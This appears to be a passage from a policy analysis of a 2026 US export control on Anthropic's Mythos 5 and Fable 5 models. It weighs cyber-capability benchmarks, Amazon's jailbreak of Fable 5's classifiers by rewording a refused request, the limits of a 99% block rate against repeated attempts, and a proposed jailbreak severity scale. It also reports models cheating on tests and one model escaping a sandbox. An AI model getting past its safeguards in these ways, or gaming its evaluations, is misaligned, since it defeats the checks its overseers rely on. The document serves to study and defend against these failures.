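| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: share of flags captured | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model gained some control over what the program writes to memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model caused at least a crash | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
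| CyberGym: known vulnerabilities reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by a factor of ten on the Firefox test, where Anthropic supplied known crashes and asked for an exploit. Opus 4.8 often got partway to an exploit but rarely finished one. The gap is much smaller where a crash is enough. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 crashed only about a third more targets than Opus 4.8. OSS-Fuzz comes closest to a test of discovery, since the model gets no clues about where the flaws in the open-source software are.

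Anthropic ran all these tests itself. It designed the OSS-Fuzz test, and it designed the Firefox test with Mozilla. The Firefox test ran the engine without the sandbox that would contain an attack in the real browser, so the 88.4% figure doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed against Firefox users.

Fable 5's classifiers route cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no advantage over Opus 4.8 in hacking and published no separate scores. If that's right, an attacker who couldn't get past the classifiers lost no hacking capability when Anthropic switched Fable 5 off, but one with a universal jailbreak could have lost most of the difference between the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scores. The tests therefore give an upper limit on the advantage a jailbroken Fable 5 could give, and how close an attacker could get to that limit depends on the safeguards.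 Anthropic's claim that other models could reproduce the reported jailbreak's results applies to a few specific tasks, not to the upper limit.

AISI's results are a partial check on Anthropic's. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic supplied later, completed The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, three times in ten.

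In AISI's tests, early versions of Mythos 5 also completed The Last Ones six times in ten but failed Cooling Tower. No model has completed Doing Life. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, though Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. AISI judged that the two performed similarly overall, according to Anthropic's system card. It also judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside. The ranges have no staff who respond to an intrusion, so they can't show how the model would fare against a well-defended company.

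### Was Mythos overhyped?

Doubts about Anthropic's claims began with Mythos Preview, which most outsiders couldn't test. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who accepted some of the results but thought it unclear under what conditions the model had found vulnerabilities and how much humans had helped. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarming video about the model, later put himself at "50/50" on whether its abilities had been overstated, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Woodward and Rogoyski think heavily indebted AI companies follow a commercial pattern of mixing frequent model releases with announcements about how dangerous their models may be.

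The most careful public review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, the best OpenAI model on the market at the time, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

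Epoch AI traced part of the dispute over whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview to confusion between versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did match it on the tests people cited, but some of those tests used an early version that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and others were too easy to show a difference between the models. GPT-5.5 was still a strong model, and the second to complete The Last Ones. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models.

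The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also promised those partners up to $100 million in free usage, and companies that suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them with any good model. Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than locating it in a large program, so this doesn't show that those models could have found the flaws themselves.

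The maintainers of curl, a very widely used and heavily checked program, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This is a fair test of what Mythos Preview added to those tools, but it covers only one program, which may have had few flaws left to find.

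Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Earlier scans with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found each of the 271, so people were impressed by how many Mythos Preview found and how quickly.

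The jump from 22 to 271 does not measure the marginal capability of Mythos Preview, because Mozilla would have had to run both models over the same code with the same budget and the same staff checking the results. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits "other AI models" with part of the work. The 271 figure is better evidence of the model's value to defenders than to attackers, because an attacker may need only one good flaw, while Mozilla wants to find them all. A model that finds hundreds quickly is especially useful to Mozilla, so a restriction that also cuts off defenders does more harm, which counts against its efficacy.

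Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploit writing was real but that the practical gain in finding flaws was uncertain. It thought that gain lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. It also took into account that the organisations that praised Mythos Preview had received free access to it. On this evidence, the best capability argument for the June order is that Mythos 5 could turn known flaws into attacks far more reliably than the models attackers could otherwise use.

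### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol, the strongest of the three versions, as "High" in cybersecurity but below "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's scale. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It is Critical if, for example, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

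To test whether Sol reached the Critical level, OpenAI had it search widely used software, including browsers, for days at a time. Sol found credible memory flaws and built some parts of exploits, but never a complete one. OpenAI attributed the failure mainly to Sol's poor judgement about which leads to pursue. OpenAI defined the levels and ran this test while preparing to sell the model, so results from outsiders are stronger evidence.

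The same document reports that Sol scored 95% on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 85%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in two. AISI's earlier post reported three completions in ten for GPT-5.5, which shows that counts this small can vary. Sol reached step 21 of Doing Life in three of ten attempts but never finished it.

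The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* were less dramatic. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave Sol 197 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws, and Sol solved 19. Its finds included previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database server and in several current phone models. But GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, had also found the most severe ones, and Irregular judged Sol only slightly stronger overall.

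Irregular's results suggest that an attacker limited to GPT-5.5 during the 13-day delay to Sol's public release would have been only slightly less capable than one with Sol, while AISI's network simulation suggests a much larger gap. Both could be right, since Irregular's challenges mostly depend on finding flaws in real products, and AISI's simulation depends on carrying out a long series of steps along a path that the designers built in.

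One of Irregular's cases shows how quickly a model can use a published security fix to build an attack. Sol had to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. The software's developers had added the fix to the public source code 55 minutes before the test began, but the installed version didn't have it yet. Sol noticed the fix, worked out the flaw from it, and broke out within five hours of its publication. The developers shipped the corrected version four days later.

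### Can Sol be compared with Mythos 5?

In its announcement of the preview, OpenAI compared Sol with the older Mythos Preview. It said Sol was "competitive" with that model on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much output. This is not direct evidence of how Sol compares with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released more than two weeks before the announcement.

The two companies also calculate their ExploitBench scores differently. Anthropic pools three attempts at each vulnerability and counts a flag if the model captured it in any of them, while OpenAI pools five. More attempts can only raise a pooled score, so a model tested five times would look better than an equally good model tested three times. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 of the 16 flags (67%) in a single attempt, but scored 78% when Anthropic pooled three attempts.

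Two other tests allow a rougher comparison. On The Last Ones, Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in six. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of 11 multi-stage attacks, Sol succeeded in 28% of attempts, Mythos 5 in 36.7% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that different companies' CyScenarioBench scores are comparable. Sol and Mythos 5 were probably close, but each led on one test, and there were too few attempts and scenarios to rank them with confidence.

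If so, Sol would have been a good substitute for Mythos 5, but it was never public during the 18 days of the export control. The best models an ordinary customer could switch to were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and both companies monitored those.

### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

An attacker who wants to avoid a company's safeguards altogether needs an open-weight model. The best direct measure from the summer of 2026 of such a substitute for the restricted models is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two government bodies published on 23 July. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

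| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The 76.2% average comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The assessment does not name the American models, but their six and seven completed runs match the counts AISI had reported for Mythos 5 and Sol. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

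The exploit-writing result is the clearest. A model that never achieved code execution in 41 tasks is a poor replacement for one that achieved it in about half, at least for attacks that depend on that skill. In July, access to a model like Mythos 5 was very valuable to an attacker who wanted a tool for writing browser exploits.

The network result is more ambiguous, because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker using a model with a one-in-ten chance of success would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. A model with a six-in-ten chance would need three attempts to do as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full run of The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 runs at a similar price would cost about $1,000. Someone at a real company might notice the failed attempts,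 which nobody does in the simulation, and a model that usually succeeds early would then be worth far more.

These chances are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the true success rate is 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten attempts, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. The average number of steps is stronger evidence that Kimi K3 was behind, because it takes into account how far every run got.

UK AISI and CAISI called the work preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only some tests, so the model's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores are based on more tasks and kinds of skill.

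Kimi K3 was also released too late to substitute for Mythos 5 during the June control. The substitute at that time was GLM-5.2. CAISI dates its open-weight release to 16 June, four days after the letter, and judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. An attacker limited to open-weight models would therefore have been further behind Mythos 5 in June than the Kimi K3 figures suggest.

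### Why people can still dispute the results

UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' safeguards for their tests, as most testers do. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but an outsider can't get a closed model without its safeguards. The results describe what a vetted partner, a thief or a very successful jailbreaker would have and not, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the American models as companies ordinarily serve them. For everyone else, the gap between Kimi K3 and a public American model was smaller than the table shows, and for some tasks Kimi K3 may have been more useful.

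Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance. AISI normally limits models on its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and it solved the sixth every time too when AISI removed the limit. AISI allows 100 million tokens on the ranges and expects the best models would do even better with more.

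Open-weight models may have even more room to improve. AISI says its tests probably understate them slightly, because it didn't specially tune its set-up for them. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested open-weight models on ten break-in scenarios and found that DeepSeek v4 Pro was weaker than GLM 5.1 on its own but contributed something when the two worked together. Attackers can combine models this way, but most published tests score one model at a time. Closed models also have room to improve. OpenAI later trained a version of Sol, GPT-5.6-Cyber, specifically to find unknown flaws and build exploits. If testers underestimate both open-weight and closed models, their estimates of marginal capability could be too high or too low.

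Models also cheat on these tests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Sol exploited loopholes in its software tasks so often that METR didn't consider the score a robust measurement, according to OpenAI's summary. In its cyber tests, AISI saw attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples and 15% of GPT-5.5's. A model that reaches the answer through a loophole gets credit for a skill it may not have. But discarding those attempts could understate the danger, because finding unintended ways through a system is part of what makes a good hacker.

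Some of the testers also had a stake in the results. In April, Anthropic gained from persuading people that Mythos Preview was far more capable than any other model. In June, with its products off the market, it gained from showing that other models could do the same things as Fable 5. The two claims are compatible, since the first was about the whole model and the second about a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic notes that its own researchers, along with others from OpenAI and Google, contributed to ExploitGym.

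Governments also have a stake in the results. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had ordered the June restrictions, and Lutnick publicly presented the Kimi K3 result as a sign of American leadership. A wide American lead makes access to American models look worth controlling. AISI's results are the most useful here because it has no export controls to defend or models to sell, although it relies on companies for early access, and some of its findings are published in those companies' documents.

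### The open-weight substitute in late 2026

In September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Barry also ranked it first in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index. Irregular's results were more mixed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model succeeded at some multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in other tests.

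Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, and it refused none of the tasks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost of each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42 and notes that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

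For attacks on company networks, Mythos 5's marginal capability over the best open-weight model fell from large in June to roughly nothing by the end of the year. If Commerce had kept its licence requirement, the control would have denied attackers this advantage for about five months. The gap in exploit writing may not have closed as quickly. Mythos 5 had its clearest lead there, Kimi K3 did worst there in July, and AISI's December comparison covers only the ranges.

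Anthropic's best models have also improved since June. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in the company's own hacking tests. Officials therefore can't use Kimi K3.1 Pro's result against Mythos 5 to judge what they would gain by restricting Mythos 5.1.

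## The disputed Amazon finding and the tests of Fable 5's safeguards

How close an attacker could get to Mythos 5's test scores depended on how well Fable 5's classifiers worked. The government acted after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do work that the classifiers were supposed to block. The people who have read Amazon's report and written about it largely agree on what the model did but disagree about how much it mattered.

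### What Amazon's researchers did

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of software flaws, and asked for her opinion. She described the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of Luta Security, the company she founded. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but did much of the same work when the researchers reworded the request. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing patches.

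Anthropic says that Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. This code may be the same output that Moussouris describes, because a script that checks a patch usually has to try the attack that the patch should stop.

The experiment reasonably tested whether a safeguard held, but it was a poor test of what an attacker would gain because the researchers chose flaws they already knew about. A model may recognise a catalogued flaw from its training data, and a planted flaw may be easier to spot than a real one. The researchers ran the same requests on three models, which could have shown whether Fable 5 did anything the others couldn't, but Moussouris does not report how the three compared.

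*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and gave its warning in response to a government request for feedback. An investor has little to gain from getting a company's main product withdrawn, so the warning deserves some weight.

### How the government, Anthropic and Moussouris read it

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account in a post on X, which Nolan (2026) summarises in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's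 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem. Sacks and the official were defending their own side's decision, and both complained more about Anthropic's response than about the particular flaws Amazon had found.

The officials' position makes most sense if the finding was a warning about the safeguards in general. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's work convinced officials that more dangerous jailbreaks would soon follow. Nolan notes that an official also told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they had not reached Mythos's level. On this view, it hardly matters that a weaker model can find the same bugs, because a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could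 expose Mythos 5, while one in Opus 4.8's exposes only Opus 4.8 itself.

Anthropic had set the classifiers to block any request that did not look clearly safe, including many that were probably harmless. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin. A jailbreak can get requests in the margin past the classifiers without unlocking harmful behaviour, and Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding was of this kind.

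This explanation fits the bugs better than it fits the exploit. In a list published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic counts fixing known flaws as benign and finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk. But it counts developing exploits as high-risk, which it says Fable 5 should block. By that list, the single exploit demonstration seems to have gone beyond the margin, even if the flaw was simple and the researchers did part of the work.

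Moussouris did not think the researchers had bypassed anything. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considered help with this the most valuable thing a model can do for security. She thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for targets. A classifier that sees only the request and the answer often can't distinguish defenders from attackers.

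Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She did have a long-standing position on the issue. She had spent years on an American expert group that won exemptions for defensive security work from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement. She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

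About 100 security professionals had signed an open letter against the controls by 15 June, according to Kahn. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories argued that models of this class were very good at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good", and that several other models could do the kind of review Amazon described. The signatories know the field well, so their letter is good evidence of what defenders stood to lose. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper.

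### Anthropic's retest

During the shutdown, Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. For the one exploit demonstration, Anthropic lists eight models, and all eight reproduced it:

- from Anthropic, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8;
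- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5;
- from Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.7.

Fable 5's marginal capability for these tasks was therefore about zero. An attacker who lost access on 12 June could have done the same work with another model. One of the eight models came from a Chinese company, so an order covering every American model would still have left a substitute.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone who has Amazon's report can check the claim fairly easily, because most of the eight models were on public sale. The government and Amazon both have the report, and neither is known to have disputed the claim. The retest is weakened by Anthropic's failure to give success rates. Anthropic says the other models "could" do the tasks, which would be true whether a model succeeded every time or needed fifty attempts.

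The retest shows that the reported bypass gave access only to abilities that weaker models also have, but it doesn't show whether a stronger bypass existed. All eight models passed, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, so the test was too easy to separate strong models from weak ones.

A more informative experiment would use Amazon's technique on much harder tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 did them, the technique would expose the capability the government was worried about. If the classifiers stopped Fable 5 every time, that would strongly support Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as narrow. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes no test of this kind.

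The other evidence against a stronger bypass is that people had looked for one and failed. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic, and none was known when the controls ended on 30 June. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. So Fable 5 was probably harder to break than GPT-5.5, its closest public competitor. Still, internet users could together spend far more time than the testers did looking for a jailbreak within a few months.

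### The new classifier

Anthropic trained an improved classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic found in its retest that Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. A user whom the classifier blocks may therefore still get what they wanted from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards prevent it. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the behaviour was never very dangerous, but it also means that blocking these exact requests prevents almost no harm. The new classifier is useful mainly if it also stops related requests that require abilities Opus 4.8 lacks, and the 99% figure doesn't cover those.

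The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic, which promised to reduce these errors but gave no figure for them. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence. She was at least partly right, but without a figure we can't tell how much defenders lost.

Researchers at CAISI, the testing centre inside Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If that summary is accurate, researchers in the department that ordered the shutdown thought highly of the safeguards in place when it gave the order. That makes it harder to argue that Fable 5 went on sale with poor protection. The order could still be reasonable, because even strong safeguards may not be enough for a model like Mythos 5.

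CAISI does not appear to have published this judgement itself. The centre has since changed its name, and its current page on the website of NIST, its parent agency, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has no statement about Fable 5. In early December, the centre's news list on the NIST site included assessments of several Chinese models but none of Fable 5's safeguards. Outsiders therefore have only the account of the company that benefited from the judgement, without the tests, the numbers or any reservations the researchers may have had.

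### Why a 99% block rate is not a measure of efficacy

A block rate describes one attempt, and an attacker can make many. If the classifier misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If the safeguards block 99% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% in 100 attempts and about 95% in 300. Small differences in the block rate change this chance a lot. Anthropic's post gives the rate as "over 99%", while CyberScoop gives it as 99.9%, which would lower the chance in 100 attempts to about 10%.

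The 99% figure is consistent with two patterns of misses by the classifier. If it misses at random, attempts are independent, and an attacker could eventually get through by repeating a blocked request. If it instead nearly always misses a few unusual wordings, repeating a blocked request would achieve nothing, but an attacker who found one of those wordings could reuse it and share it with others.

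Repeated attempts also give Anthropic more chances to notice the attacker. If each blocked attempt carried a 5% chance of Anthropic closing the account (an invented figure), an attacker who kept trying would have only about a 17% chance of getting through before losing the account. An attacker with a supply of new accounts could start again.

Anthropic has monitoring of this sort. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model writes a short safety assessment of each conversation after it has answered. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. These percentages measure agreement with another Anthropic classifier, so they would not reflect any harmful conversations that both missed.

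The block rate alone doesn't measure how much harm the classifier prevents, because harm also depends on how useful the unblocked answers are. Anthropic says that in the small fraction of cases where the new classifier fails, the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough for an attacker to use. If so, an attacker with a 63% chance of getting past the classifier would still gain almost nothing by succeeding. If Anthropic is wrong, one detailed answer could be enough, because an attacker needs to learn about a flaw only once.

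The research organisation FAR.AI uses a measure that comes closer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost accounts for repeated attempts and can be compared directly with the price of a substitute. If a competitor's model of similar ability costs less to jailbreak, further improvements to Fable 5's safeguards will prevent few attacks.

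### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When Amazon reported its finding, neither the industry nor the government had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. The right-hand column applies the criteria to Amazon's finding, using Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts.

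| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets far beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's retest is right |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Limited: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little effort turns the technique into an attack | Middling: a simple request, then several manual steps |
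| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low at first, high within days, after press coverage |

Under the draft rules, a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest possible rating, CJS-0. The assessor stops there, however easy or well known the jailbreak is. Amazon's finding would therefore get a CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would score high, but one that found it today would score zero because every scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but an attacker today could find the flaw without the model.

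The scale turns the incremental-risk approach into a scoring rule, and it builds in the argument Anthropic had made against the order. That doesn't make the scale wrong, since the harm a control prevents does depend on what people could use instead. But an official who saw Amazon's finding as a warning of what might come next would object that the scale rates only what a technique has produced so far.

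The draft partly allows for this objection. Assessors can raise a rating above the calculated score, though they can't lower it, and one reason to raise it is that a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and has no quick fix. Moussouris made a very similar point about Amazon's finding, but used it to argue that the finding shouldn't be treated as a jailbreak at all. It isn't clear whether an assessor could still raise the rating after the scoring has stopped at zero.

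In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. The system is modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four. A shared scale would make the next dispute easier to follow, but AI companies would still be rating flaws in their own products unless someone else did the scoring.

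### Did the order work as pressure?

Sacks said the controls were meant to make Anthropic fix the safety problem, according to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). The order looks like a success by that standard, since Anthropic had no new classifier on 12 June but had one by 30 June, and the controls ended. *AISN #76*, from the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, describes the restrictions as a response to a jailbreak "that is now addressed".

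Besides producing a classifier, the pressure may have led Anthropic to open a programme through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that the suspension gave the company a strong incentive to show that it had a credible process. Researchers can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, though it had already been working with officials on testing for nearly two years.

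Anthropic might well have dealt with Amazon's technique without an order. The company says it routinely updates its classifiers as it learns of new jailbreaks, and it had already required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

On the other hand, Anthropic considered the behaviour harmless, and blocking it annoyed paying customers, so the company had little reason to hurry. The order probably caused the fix, or at least brought it forward. But the main reason to think so is Anthropic's view that the behaviour posed little danger, and if Anthropic was right, the fix prevented little harm. If the finding was serious, the fix was worth more, but Anthropic would have had stronger reasons of its own to make it.

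It is also unclear whether a milder request would have been enough. Sacks said that Amodei refused to fix the model or withdraw it, and officials described a day of attempts at persuasion. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Ninety minutes is too short to train and test a new classifier, so if that account is right, Amodei may have refused to withdraw Fable 5 but not to fix it. Two weeks of talks might then have produced the same classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale.

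The order's scope is another difficulty for the pressure theory. It covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied to vetted partners without cybersecurity safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5's classifiers was no reason to withdraw that model. Commerce may have included Mythos 5 to increase the pressure, out of haste, or for a further aim.

Several kinds of evidence could settle more of this. Dated records of the calls and messages before 5:21 pm on 12 June would show what officials asked for and what Amodei turned down. Anthropic's engineering records would show whether work on the classifier had already begun. The reporting programme will eventually show how long Anthropic takes to fix comparable jailbreaks when no order is in force. If it usually takes two or three weeks, the order gained very little. CAISI has tested both sets of safeguards and could publish how much harder the new ones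 are to bypass with techniques that Anthropic did not train against.

Records of actual misuse are less helpful here. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the misuse cases, which involved illicit distillation, used Fable or Mythos-class models. That is mildly reassuring about the safeguards, but the report covers only notable cases Anthropic detected. It includes no hacking cases on Fable 5 from before or after the new classifier was introduced, so it can't show whether the classifier reduced misuse.

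Using an export control as pressure may also make it harder for the government to learn about the next jailbreak. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Amazon's researchers passed on a finding, and within days a company Amazon had invested in lost its two best models. Another company that finds a similar flaw may tell only the developer or no one.

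## Secondhand reports: how far anonymous and interested sources can be relied on

On 13 June, the day after the government's order, Semafor published *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), which reported that the White House had acted "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed" Mythos. Albergotti attributed this to one unnamed person "familiar with the matter". If the suspicions were correct, the order might have cut off an adversary who was already using the model, which would matter a great deal for its efficacy.

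This is a secondhand report, meaning an account of an event from someone who did not witness it or from a source the reader cannot identify. Albergotti acknowledged that it was unclear which organisation had gained access, how it had done so, and how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. The White House did not immediately respond to Semafor.

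The unnamed person in the story vouched only that officials suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos, not that one had used it. Readers could easily take the suspicion as fact, and Albergotti does so in listing the unknowns, because asking which organisation accessed the model assumes that one did.

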